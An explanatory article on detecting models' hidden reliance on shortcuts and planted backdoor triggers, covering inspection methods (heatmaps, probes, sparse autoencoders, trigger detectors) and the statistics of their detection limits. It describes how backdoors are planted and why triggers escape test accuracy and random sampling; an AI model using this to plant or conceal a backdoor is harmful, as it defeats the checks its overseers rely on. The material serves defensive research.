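# How strongly a model must rely on a hidden cue before inspection can detect it

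## What is a hidden cue, and how do researchers look for one inside a model?

A hidden cue is a feature of the input that a trained model uses to reach its answers but shouldn't. Examples include a watermark on a photograph, the background behind an animal, or a phrase that someone planted in the training text. A model that depends on such a cue can appear to work well until the cue disappears or, if an attacker planted it, until the attacker uses it. Researchers have therefore built methods that inspect the model itself for signs of this dependence. They can more easily establish whether these methods detect heavy dependence than whether they detect slight or occasional dependence.

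A well-known case comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from millions of adjustable numbers, its weights) on scans from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans, so a program could do well by ranking scans by hospital alone, without using any sign of disease in the lungs. Such rankings are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a random scan with pneumonia ranks above a random scan without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking by hospital alone scored 0.861. The network scored 0.931 on new scans from the two systems mixed together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on NIH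 scans alone, where knowing the hospital cannot help. It scored 0.815 on scans from a third system, in Indiana.

A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH scans. One cue it used was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Later accounts make a stronger claim than the study did. For example, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that pneumonia networks rely on the tokens. Zech and colleagues had indirect evidence for that. They showed that the hospital could be identified from most regions of the image, with or without the token, and that the pneumonia scores were consistent with the network using that information.

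The network is old and small by present standards, but large pretrained image models do not solve the problem either, according to *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026). A review, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), describes a test of 20 such models for tissue slides, in which several models grouped images more by medical centre than by biology.

### Shortcuts, triggers and the limits of test accuracy

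The token is a shortcut, a cue that a model picks up by accident because it appeared alongside the right answer in the training data. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes shortcuts from spurious correlations. The correlation between the token and pneumonia exists in the data, and it becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it.

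A trigger is a cue that someone plants on purpose to switch on a chosen behaviour, and the planted link between the two is a backdoor. In *BadNets*, an early demonstration, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added doctored pictures to the training data of a street-sign classifier, which then read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. In a language model, the trigger is typically a word or phrase in the prompt. The distinction between planted and accidental cues is not sharp. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, found that attackers can sometimes exploit ordinary shortcuts just as they would triggers.

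Ordinary test accuracy misses a shortcut because the test data pair the cue with the same labels as the training data, so a model that uses it still answers correctly. It misses a trigger for the opposite reason, which is that the test data don't contain the trigger. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of a shortcut. A network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. It passed a test with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. *Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with real chest X-rays, selected so that every enlarged heart came from one X-ray view and every normal heart from another. Accuracy was 97.9% with that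 pairing and about 40% when it was reversed. A network that used only the view would have scored close to zero after the reversal, so this one probably relied partly on the view and partly on the heart itself.

Average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on a cue. If the cue points to the right answer in 95 of 100 test scans and the model gets only those right, its accuracy is 95%, even though it fails on all five of the others. Ye and colleagues define worst-group error as the error rate on whichever combination of answer and cue the model handles worst, which here would be 100%.

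When the cue is a trigger, it is absent from the test data. Gu and colleagues' street-sign classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images, and no buyer would think to test it on stop signs with the trigger sticker.

### Four quantities that come apart

Discussions of hidden cues often confuse four things. The training dose is how much training tied the cue to an answer, measured by the share or number of examples that carried the cue, or by the length of training on them. Reliance is how much the model's output changes when only the cue is added or removed, for example by painting the token out of a scan without altering the lungs. Encoding is the presence of information about the cue in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it processes an input. The fourth is what an inspector can see, which is the reading a particular method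 gives on a particular set of inputs.

A model can encode a cue without relying on it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a résumé-screening model that may represent the applicant's gender internally without basing its score on it. The review of medical models makes the same point about hospitals and scanners, and recommends making controlled changes to the cue before claiming that a model relies on it.

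An ultrasound experiment shows that the four quantities need not change together. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) describes networks that identify which part of a fetus an image shows (head, abdomen, femur or thorax). In one training set, three scanner models supplied equal numbers of images of each part. In another, one scanner supplied around 70% of the images of each part, so the dose roughly doubled. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 99.0% to 98.3%. Encoding also changed little, since a small classifier that predicted the scanner from the activations had an AUROC of 0.917 on the balanced network and 0.942 on the biased one. But the overlap between the weights that the network used for body parts and the weights that identify the scanner stayed at chance level after balanced training and rose after biased training.

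An inspector would have accepted both networks based on test accuracy alone, but rejected both if they assumed that a network relies on the scanner whenever the scanner can be identified from inside it. The overlap in weights distinguished the two networks, but it measures reliance only indirectly. Nobody changed the scanner behind an image to see whether the answer changed, and the overlap cannot show whether the network used the scanner to guess the body part or the body part to guess the scanner.

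### How the inspection methods work

An attribution map, or heatmap, colours each part of an input by its contribution to one output. The chest X-ray study *RoentMod* explains that the usual method for images is to compute the gradient, which measures how much the prediction would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Refinements such as SmoothGrad average this over several noisy copies of the image. If the pneumonia network depends on the metal token, the map should highlight the corner containing it. For text, each word gets a score instead. Each map covers only one input, so a map of a scan without a token can't show how the network would respond to one.

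Unlike a map, which scores pixels, training-data attribution scores training examples. One version, influence functions, estimates how the model's error on a test scan would change if a given training scan had counted slightly more or less, and ranks the training scans by that estimate. If the top-ranked scans for a test scan with a token also contain tokens, but their lungs have little in common, the inspector has a lead, provided she notices the tokens.

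A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations of a finished model. The inspector collects activations from scans with and without the token and fits a weighted sum, which Fel and colleagues write as

q(z) = ⟨z, v⟩ + b

Here z is the list of activations, v is a list of weights of the same length, ⟨z, v⟩ is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and b is a constant. A high q means the probe predicts that the token is present. If the probe is accurate on new scans, the activations encode the token. The procedure doesn't use the model's own answer.

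A concept activation test starts like a probe. The inspector chooses a concept and finds a direction in the activations that separates examples of it from other examples. Unlike a probe, the test also uses the model's answer. It measures whether a small push along that direction raises the model's score for pneumonia, and reports the share of scans on which it does. The best-known version is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The test covers only the concepts the inspector chooses, so she has to think of the token before she can test for it.

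A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of features, with a penalty that keeps all but a few features off for any one input. The inspector then names each feature by looking at which inputs switch it on. One feature might respond to metal in the corner of the image. Fel and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to pick out unwanted features in chest X-rays automatically. Finding such a feature is evidence that the model encodes the cue, but to show that the model relies on it, someone must alter the feature and see the diagnosis change.

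A trigger detector takes a whole model and scores how likely it is to contain a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe two main strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It works best when the inspector has reference models, trained in the same way without the cue, which show how much normal models differ from one another. Trigger inversion searches for a patch or phrase that pushes many different inputs towards the same wrong answer. Some such change exists for almost any model, so it is suspicious only when it is unusually small or effective.

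### Hits, false alarms and AUROC

Suppose a trigger detector examines 20 backdoored models and 20 clean ones, and flags 16 of the backdoored models and 2 of the clean ones. Its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. The inspector can usually get more hits by lowering the score at which the detector flags a model, but this also produces more false alarms. A hit rate therefore means little unless the false-alarm rate is reported with it.

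AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. If three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one. The backdoored model scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods, but it can make them look better than they are in practice. If the detector with 80% hits and 10% false alarms screens 1,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors, it will flag about 8 of the 10, together with about 99 clean models.

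### Weak reliance, rare reliance and the dose-response curve

A model can depend on a cue only a little in two ways. In weak reliance, the cue has a small effect on most inputs that contain it. For example, adding the metal token to a scan might raise the network's estimate of pneumonia by three percentage points on almost every scan. Rare reliance is a large effect on few inputs. The token could do nothing on 19 scans out of 20 and add 60 points on the twentieth, perhaps because the lungs on that scan are hard to read. The average effect is three points in both cases.

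When reliance is weak, every heatmap of a scan with a token carries the same faint mark, which an inspector must distinguish from the marks that normal networks produce. When reliance is rare, a few heatmaps show a strong mark and most show none. An inspector who opens 20 of them at random has about a 36% chance of missing all the affected scans, however good the heatmaps are. A backdoor is an extreme case of rare reliance because the trigger controls the output completely, but only on inputs that hardly anyone except the attacker will send.

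Researchers could measure how much reliance a method needs by plotting a dose-response curve, with training dose or reliance on the horizontal axis and the method's reading or hit rate on the vertical axis. If the false-alarm rate is held at 10%, a method that can't detect the cue will still flag about 10% of the affected models, so the hit-rate curve should start near 10% and rise from there. The method's detection limit is the reliance at which its hit rate reaches a stated level, such as 80%.

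Zech and colleagues varied how well a hidden cue, the patient's hospital system, predicted pneumonia. They drew groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how unevenly pneumonia was spread over two hospital systems. When the rates were equal, the networks scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, they scored 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana figures are rough because that system had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap widened as the imbalance grew. The study did not run an inspection method on each network to find when the cue became detectable.

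Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran inspection methods on networks trained with a hospital tag pasted onto X-rays of hands. They compared networks that the tag swayed in more than 85% of cases with networks that it swayed in fewer than 10%, but did not test networks between those levels.

The choice between dose and reliance for the horizontal axis matters most at the low end. If a method finds nothing in a network trained with the token on only a handful of scans, the method may have missed a real dependence, or the network may never have learned one. Researchers can find out which by adding and removing the token and recording how the diagnosis changes.

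## How is a model's reliance on a cue set and measured?

A researcher can measure a model's reliance on a cue by running the model on, say, a thousand inputs with and without the cue, then reducing the thousand comparisons to one number. There are several ways to do this, and the choice matters because one measure can be zero even when another shows an effect on every input.

### Counting flips and measuring shifts

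Adebayo and colleagues use a spurious score, which counts changed answers. Write x for an input without the cue, x + c for the same input with the cue added, ŷ for the model's answer, and j for the target class, the answer that training tied to the cue. The score is

score = P( ŷ(x + c) = j | ŷ(x) ≠ j )

The score is the share of inputs that move to the target class when the cue is added, counting only cue-free inputs that the model does not already assign to that class. Suppose the pneumonia network classifies 1,000 scans without a token as healthy. If it classifies 300 of them as pneumonia after a token is pasted into the corner of each, the score is 0.30.

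The score ignores everything that happens short of a changed answer. Imagine a second network in which the token raises the estimated probability of pneumonia by 0.05 on every scan, and no scan starts close enough to the cut-off for that to change the diagnosis. Its score is zero, although the token affects every patient. The mean probability change does register the effect:

mean change = (1/n) Σ [ p(j | xᵢ + c) − p(j | xᵢ) ]

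Here p(j | xᵢ) is the probability the model gives the target class for input i, and n is the number of inputs. The second network has a mean change of 0.05. The mean can also be misleading, because a cue that raises the probability on half the scans and lowers it equally on the other half has a mean change of zero.

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, use a measure that falls between these two. They calculate the share of test inputs on which the target class's probability rises by more than one divided by the number of classes (0.10 for ten classes), whether or not the answer changes. Confusingly, they also call this a spurious score. The table applies all three measures to invented networks, with a cut-off of 0.50 for diagnosing pneumonia and a threshold of 0.10 for the last column.

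| Network | Effect of the token on 1,000 scans | Share that flip to pneumonia | Mean probability change | Share that gain more than 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 scans go from 0.20 to 0.80, the rest stay put | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| B | every scan goes from 0.20 to 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | every scan goes from 0.20 to 0.35 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

Networks A and C have similar mean changes, but A ranks above C in one of the other two columns and below it in the other. This matters for experiments on inspection methods because B and C would both count as normal under the 10% limit that Adebayo and colleagues set for their comparison group, so that group could include networks that rely weakly on the cue.

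A flip rate is a looser measure that counts every changed answer, whatever the direction. It suits cases where the researcher swaps one value of a cue for another. In *BeliefSim*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether a given person would believe a claim, then swapped the person's gender, age group, education or area and counted the changed predictions. Because a flip could be legitimate if the two groups really differ, they repeated the test on claims that people in both groups had judged alike, where the attribute carried no information and any flip was an error.

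Researchers can also remove the cue from inputs that already contain it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for classifiers that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" is correlated with contradiction. One language model rewrites an example to remove the word while preserving the relation between the sentences. A second language model checks the meaning, and a short program checks that the word is gone. Ravuru and Srivastava count the cue as used only if the average drop in the probability of contradiction exceeds a set minimum and is statistically significant. When an example contains several cues, the rewrite normally removes them together, so part of the drop attributed to "never" may be due to another cue.

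Adding a cue and removing it can give different results. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that if a model answers yes when either of two features is present, removing one changes nothing while the other remains. A network that diagnoses pneumonia from either a token or cloudy lungs will still diagnose it if the token is removed from a scan with cloudy lungs, but adding the token to a scan with clear lungs would change the diagnosis.

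Measured reliance also depends on what replaces the cue. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked language models which of two patients should come first. They measured reliance as the mean change in the probability of choosing a patient when they changed only certain fields, such as the insurer, to values typical of another racial group. With real hospital records, these swaps shifted Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Many of the swaps left the fields unchanged, but the shift was still only 0.5 points among the 379 pairs where something changed. When Wu and Xiao instead swapped a private insurer for the public programme Medicaid, the model's choices shifted by 40.3 points. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the second test also made Medicaid predictive of the outcome. Still, an average near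 zero over one set of swaps doesn't show that the field has no effect on a model's choices.

Zero is not always the right baseline. Yang and colleagues found that adding a pattern to the test images, especially a large one, lowered accuracy even in networks trained without any altered images. If a clean pneumonia network changes its answer on 4% of scans because the token looks out of place, then most of a 0.06 score in another network does not come from its training. Only a comparison with reference models can reveal this. Measuring small scores also requires many inputs. If the answer changes on none of 1,000 scans, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

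### The cue alone against the genuine evidence alone

Another approach is to show the model only the cue, then only the genuine evidence, and compare its accuracy on the two. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) does this with pictures of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds. The network has to identify which of ten kinds of clothing is shown. The cue is a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a colour tint over the whole image.

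For the evidence-only test, they keep the clothing and replace everything else with the average background colour. For the cue-only test, they keep just the square, the background or the tint. When the cue is the background, they also fill in the area where the clothing was, since an empty outline in the shape of a shoe would give the answer away. The difference is

Φ = A_FG − A_SC

where A_FG is accuracy on the clothing (the foreground) alone and A_SC is accuracy on the shortcut alone. A network that scores 0.85 on the clothing and 0.60 on the cue has Φ = 0.25, so the clothing dominates. A network that scores 0.90 on both and one that scores 0.10 on both have the same Φ of zero, and Dembinsky and colleagues accordingly read Φ together with the two accuracies.

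High accuracy on the cue alone shows that the network can use the cue, but not that the cue affects its answer on a complete image. The network might use the cue only when no other information is available. Zhou and colleagues found a related problem with an existing dataset of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the animal. A network trained on it scored well on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together. They concluded that such a network can't be assumed to rely on the background, although the dataset's creators had assumed that it did.

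Dembinsky and colleagues supplement Φ with a test on complete images. They measure accuracy with the cue paired with the clothing as in training, and then with the cue assigned at random. If accuracy is lower with random assignment, the network was using the cue on images that also showed the clothing. Together the two tests provide most of what an experimenter needs, but they don't measure the cue's effect on individual images, which can be measured by adding and removing the cue.

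Researchers can also use these accuracies to divide credit between the genuine evidence and the cue. Zhou and colleagues do this with the Shapley value from game theory, which here averages the accuracy a feature adds when it is included first and when it is included second. In a two-class task, for example, guessing might give an accuracy of 0.50, the genuine evidence alone 0.75, and the cue 1.00 with or without the genuine evidence. The cue then adds 0.50 if included first and 0.25 if second, an average of 0.375. The genuine evidence adds 0.25 if first and nothing if second, an average of 0.125. The cue therefore gets 75% of the credit. This share is a convention for dividing up accuracy, and it can differ from the cue's effect on any one input.

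### How experimenters set the level

Nobody can dial reliance directly. Experimenters change the training data, train a model, and then measure what they got.

The simplest way to vary a model's reliance on a cue is to change the share of examples that carry it. "Share" can mean either coverage, the share of a class that carries the cue, or precision, the share of cue carriers that belong to the class. If 5% of pneumonia scans have a token and no healthy scan does, coverage is 5% and precision is 100%. If every scan has a token in one of two colours, and the colour matches the diagnosis 80% of the time, the cue is always present but wrong in 20% of scans.

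Experiments differ in whether they vary precision or coverage. Adebayo and colleagues gave their hospital tag to all the children in one age group and nobody else, so precision and coverage were both 100%. Yang and colleagues kept precision at 100% and lowered coverage to as little as one image. Dembinsky and colleagues gave every training image a cue that matched the right class with probability 0.50, 0.80 or 0.95, where chance would be 0.10. Two experiments with a reported "5% dose" may therefore produce very different models.

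Experimenters can also add counterexamples, where the cue appears without the usual answer. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) applies this to Tülu3, an open language model that had learned to end some answers with "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from one set of maths examples in the training data, and two-part maths problems trigger it. The experimenters varied how many of the maths examples kept the phrase and how many had it deleted. When no examples contained the phrase, the model never produced it. Otherwise, how often it appeared varied with the mix, so the experimenters could set reliance fairly directly.

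In all these designs, a model could in principle ignore the cue and learn the task properly. Zhou and colleagues rule this out by label reassignment, which makes the genuine evidence less reliable. For a task with two classes, the procedure is to

1. keep each example's label with probability r, and switch it to the other class otherwise;
2. add the cue according to the new label, for example by putting a watermark on every image now labelled positive;
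3. train the model on the result, and test it on fresh examples altered in the same way.

A model that doesn't use the watermark can't predict which labels were switched, so its expected accuracy is at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. If r is 0.75, even a model that identifies every bird correctly will match the new labels only 75% of the time. A network with 90% accuracy on a large test set must therefore be using the watermark.

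The binomial distribution determines how large the test set must be, because it gives the probability that a network scores well by chance. With r at 0.75, a network that ignored the watermark would reach 0.90 about 9% of the time on 20 images, but less than once in a million on 200. Small margins are much harder to establish. With r at 0.95, a network that ignored the watermark would still reach 0.97 on 200 images about one time in eight. So label reassignment works best for certifying heavy reliance, and certifying weak reliance takes a bigger test set.

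Zhou and colleagues trained 120 networks on bird photographs, with r at six levels from 0.5 to 1.0, to check heatmaps against them. At 0.5, the original image content doesn't help predict the label, so the network can only learn the cue. At 1.0, no labels change and the bird alone is enough for a perfect score, so the score no longer proves that the network relies on the cue.

### Why dose is not reliance

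Yang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of altered training images that has any effect. They took three standard sets of small images, with 50,000 or 60,000 training examples each, and added a fixed pattern to between 0 and 5,000 images of one class, the target class. They trained five networks for each number of altered images, then added the pattern to test images and measured the share on which the target class's probability rose by more than 0.10. One altered image in 60,000 could raise this share. For the pattern that was easiest to learn, the share rose clearly between zero and three altered images in all six plotted combinations of dataset and target class.

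That pattern was random noise over the whole image at full brightness, about as conspicuous as a cue can be. Small squares in one place produced lower scores at the same dose. Across the seven patterns, the score rose with how much the pattern changed the image, with correlations of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.98 on the three datasets. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, staying between 97.6% and 98.3% on handwritten digits at every dose.

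The dose at which reliance seems to begin depends on the measure. The probability measure began to shift at one to three altered images, while accuracy on images with the pattern added began to fall further only at around 10 to 100. This is probably because the first few examples change the probabilities without changing many answers, as in networks B and C above.

The same paper gives a mathematical account for a much simpler case, linear regression with two classes. Let γ be the share of the target class that carries the cue. When γ is close to zero, adding the cue changes the output by approximately

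Δ ≈ kγ

The slope k is larger when the cue is strong compared with the random variation in the part of the input where it appears. The curve is steep but has no jump, because Δ is zero at γ = 0 and grows in proportion to γ from there. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe this as a phase transition at zero, with reliance appearing abruptly once any examples carry the cue. If the squared strength of the cue is 1,000 times the variance of the noise, the steep part ends by roughly γ = 0.1%, so a researcher who tried only 0%, 1% and 10% would see an apparent jump. Yang and colleagues state that they do not claim the analysis carries over to neural networks.

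Results with ordinary photographs varied more. Yang and colleagues removed every picture with a given setting, such as autumn, from a training set, then put back a few that all showed one kind of object, such as aeroplanes. They then checked whether the network labelled other objects in autumn scenes as aeroplanes. Putting back ten such pictures had a significant effect in only five of nine trials.

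In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) offered an early explanation for such differences. They proposed that a language model's use of a feature after further training depends on how easily the feature can be extracted from the model's activations beforehand and how much evidence the new training data provide. The amount of evidence is close to what this field calls dose. Ease of extraction depends on the model and the cue, and the experimenter doesn't set it by changing how many examples carry the cue.

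More recent experiments train a model on pairs of features that predict the correct group equally well, then test which feature it uses. Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to sort passages into two groups that differed in two ways. In one case, the first group was computer code with Spanish text and the second was English prose, so the model could have scored perfectly in training by using either the language or whether the passage was code. They then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, where the two features indicated different groups, and the model sorted them by language.

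They repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and fitted a single number, its strength, to each feature. In pairs left out of the fitting, the model followed the stronger feature 92.4% of the time. Language was among the strongest features, while lying and flattery were among the weakest. Exaggerating the weaker feature, for example by making every sentence of a passage an outrageous lie, could change which feature the model followed when the two were close in strength, but not when they were far apart. When two features were nearly equal, training again on the same data sometimes produced a model that followed the other feature. The experiments are rough, since AI agents did most of the work and nobody reviewed the code in detail, but rankings in several larger models and other model families were similar. If the results hold up, a model can rely almost entirely on one of two cues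 with the same dose and hardly at all on the other.

Reliance depends on the model as well as the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same sentence pairs. Of ten cues that correlated with an answer in the data, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. RoBERTa was unaffected by the cues for contradiction that BERT used. In a test on film reviews, they found cues that correlated with the label but none that the model used.

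In Dembinsky and colleagues' results, the network with the coloured square did better on the cue alone than on the clothing alone at all three levels of correlation, even when the square was right only half the time. With the background or the tint, the network relied mostly on the clothing at a match of 0.50, the two accuracies were close at 0.80, and the cue dominated at 0.95. A match of 0.80 therefore meant heavy reliance on a square but roughly equal reliance on a tint and the clothing. Three levels are too few to locate the crossover from clothing to cue or to show how sharp it is.

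They also changed how the network trained while leaving the correlation alone. Explanation-guided learning adds information to training about which part of each image should matter. One version adds training images that show only the clothing. This shifted the networks towards the clothing most reliably when the cue was a square, or a background that nearly always matched. Other versions penalise the network when its heatmap highlights anything outside the clothing. These raised the clothing's share of the heatmap by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with randomly assigned cues by at most 1.6 points. No version helped much when the correlation was weak, because the networks already relied little on the cue.

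A model's reliance on a cue can even stay almost flat when the evidence for the cue changes a lot. Wu and Xiao showed four language models 80 example patients and varied how well certain fields predicted a patient's risk. This evidence was in the prompt, not the training data, but the comparison is similar to varying a training dose. They fitted a standard statistical model to the same examples to see how much weight the fields deserved. For each point that the statistical model's reliance rose, the reliance of three of the language models rose by an average of 0.05 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash shifted its choices by 24 points when the fields predicted nothing, and by 21 points when the statistical model shifted by 23.

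## What decides the smallest reliance an inspection can detect?

If the pneumonia network gives a little weight to the metal token, the token will change an inspection's reading slightly. The inspector can notice that change only if it is large compared with the variation between networks trained without the cue and the variation in any one network's readings across scans. The equation below combines these three quantities. It is an illustration, not a published law, but it shows which kinds of extra work lower the detection limit.

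### The cue's effect and two kinds of noise

Suppose the inspector makes a heatmap of each scan that contains a token, and records how much of the map's brightness falls on the token. Her reading for scan i is

yᵢ = μ + β + u + eᵢ

Here μ is the average reading for normal networks and β is what the cue adds. The term u is the amount by which this particular network would differ from the average even without the cue. It is the same for every scan, and varies between networks with standard deviation τ. The term eᵢ varies from scan to scan with standard deviation σ. When she averages over n scans, the variance of the average is

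τ² + σ²/n

More scans shrink the second term and leave the first alone.

The equation assumes that β is the same on every scan, so it describes weak reliance. It also assumes that the scans are independent, both kinds of noise follow bell curves, and the reference networks differ from the suspect only in lacking the cue. The last assumption fails easily. Khilar (2026) found in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that changing the learning rate alone can make clean models set off an alarm.

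If the reading rises by k for each unit of reliance, the effect β is k times the reliance, where k is a property of the method. A method with k near zero fails however many scans the inspector uses. When k is larger, a cue can still be missed because the test used too few scans or a poor set of reference networks, which is a fault in the test, not the method.

### How many inputs weak reliance needs

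Start with the easiest case, in which normal networks are all alike (τ = 0) and the inspector knows μ. She raises the alarm when her average exceeds μ by more than a threshold c. The average has a standard error of σ/√n. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, c must be 1.645 standard errors, because 5% of a bell curve lies above that point. For a hit rate of 80%, which statisticians call a power of 80%, β must lie a further 0.842 standard errors above c. So

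β = (1.645 + 0.842) σ/√n

and therefore

n = 6.18 σ²/β²

Halving the effect quadruples the number of scans needed to detect it. With σ = 1, detecting an effect of 0.2 takes 155 scans, an effect of 0.1 takes 619, and an effect of 0.05 takes 2,474.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the corresponding formula for comparing two language models on the same questions. Miller tests for a difference in either direction, which raises the constant from 6.18 to 7.85. In his example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. His formula also separates the variation between questions from the randomness of each answer. With 198 questions, sampling ten answers to each instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.5. Sampling more answers could not lower it below about 6.6, because the choice of questions also adds noise.

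The number of inputs is also misleading if they aren't independent. A thousand scans of ten patients may be worth little more than ten scans. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with sets of 100 school maths problems generated from templates. A language model's score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only ten templates. Error bars based on the bell curve are also usually too narrow below a few hundred data points, according to Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The figure of 155 is therefore closer to a minimum than to a safe sample size.

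### Why more inputs don't remove the differences between networks

Now let normal networks differ. The inspector has to estimate μ from R reference networks, and if she runs each of them on n scans as well, the smallest effect she can detect 80% of the time is

β = 2.49 √[(1 + 1/R)(τ² + σ²/n)]

As n grows, σ²/n shrinks toward zero, but τ² remains. With 12 reference networks, the number *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) used, the cue must move the reading by about 2.6τ, or 2.6 times the standard deviation between normal networks, even with unlimited scans. The table shows the smallest detectable effect for σ = 1.

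| Scans | Normal networks all alike, μ known | τ = 0.1, 12 reference networks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 155 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 619 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

In the left-hand column, 155 scans are enough to detect an effect of 0.2, but in the right-hand column the chance of detecting it never rises above about 61%, however many scans the inspector takes. Adding reference networks hardly helps either, because even an infinite number would lower the limit only from 2.6τ to 2.5τ.

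These figures treat τ as known. If the inspector must estimate it from 12 networks, she needs a t-test, and the limit rises to about 2.8τ. Neuropsychologists have the same problem when they compare one patient with a few healthy people. *A taste for words and sounds*, a case study of a person who tastes what they hear, explains that with fewer than 50 controls, ordinary standard scores exaggerate how abnormal the patient is. The psychologist Robert McIntosh points out that the statistical power of such comparisons has hard upper limits.

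A simpler rule flags the suspect only if its reading is higher than that of every reference network. With 12 references, the false-alarm rate is 1 in 13, or 7.7%, because a normal suspect is equally likely to have any rank among the 13 networks. A 5% rate requires 19 references.

The size of τ depends on the reading. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports a case in which three image networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, had three different patterns of explanation. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) also found that individual heatmaps vary between training runs, but that correlations computed from them stayed stable. An inspector may therefore gain more by changing what she computes from the heatmaps than by making more of them. The bell-curve assumption also looks doubtful for trigger detectors. In most rounds of the US backdoor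 programme, Reese and colleagues flagged between 4% and 14% of the clean models as possibly naturally vulnerable, because the teams' detectors misjudged them so often. A few such models can raise the false-alarm rate well above what τ would suggest.

The inspector can't estimate τ from the suspect alone, however thoroughly she examines it, because information about normal networks has to come from reference networks. Qiu had the same problem with 40 programming tasks that all came from one software project. Error bars calculated by resampling projects from that set never contained the right score, since there was only one project to resample. Information about how projects differ had to come from outside the set.

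An inspector who knows the cue can avoid most of this problem by measuring the suspect network with and without the cue and subtracting one reading from the other. The subtraction cancels whatever made this network unusual to begin with, leaving in τ only the variation in how normal networks respond to the cue. She can't do this if she doesn't know the cue.

### Rare reliance

When a cue has a large effect on few inputs, an inspector testing random inputs must first encounter one of those few. If the effect occurs on 1% of inputs, the chance that it is absent from n random inputs is 0.99ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at n = 299, so she needs 299 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the effect at least once. If it occurs on 0.1% of inputs, she needs 2,995.

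The calculation also works in reverse. If n trials turn up nothing, *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) solves (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05 for θ, the highest rate compatible with that result, which is about 3/n. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies this to conversations with a language model. After 150 consecutive conversations without a new kind of decision, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of future conversations will contain one. This holds only if future conversations resemble past ones, so the count must restart when the mix of tasks changes.

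This condition makes triggers hard to find by sampling. The 1% in the calculation is a share of the inputs that the inspector draws from. A trigger phrase known only to an attacker almost never appears in ordinary prompts, so a million of them may reveal no more than a hundred would. Extrapolation is unlikely to help. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to successfully forecast how often certain behaviours would occur, even though the behaviours had not appeared in those sets. It based its forecasts on each query's probability of eliciting the behaviour. A backdoor may leave that probability unchanged on every prompt without the trigger, in which case there is no trend to extrapolate.

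The inspector also has to recognise an affected input when it turns up. If her method detects only half of the affected inputs, she needs 598 trials instead of 299. If it also flags 5% of ordinary inputs, 299 trials will produce about 15 false flags alongside three affected inputs.

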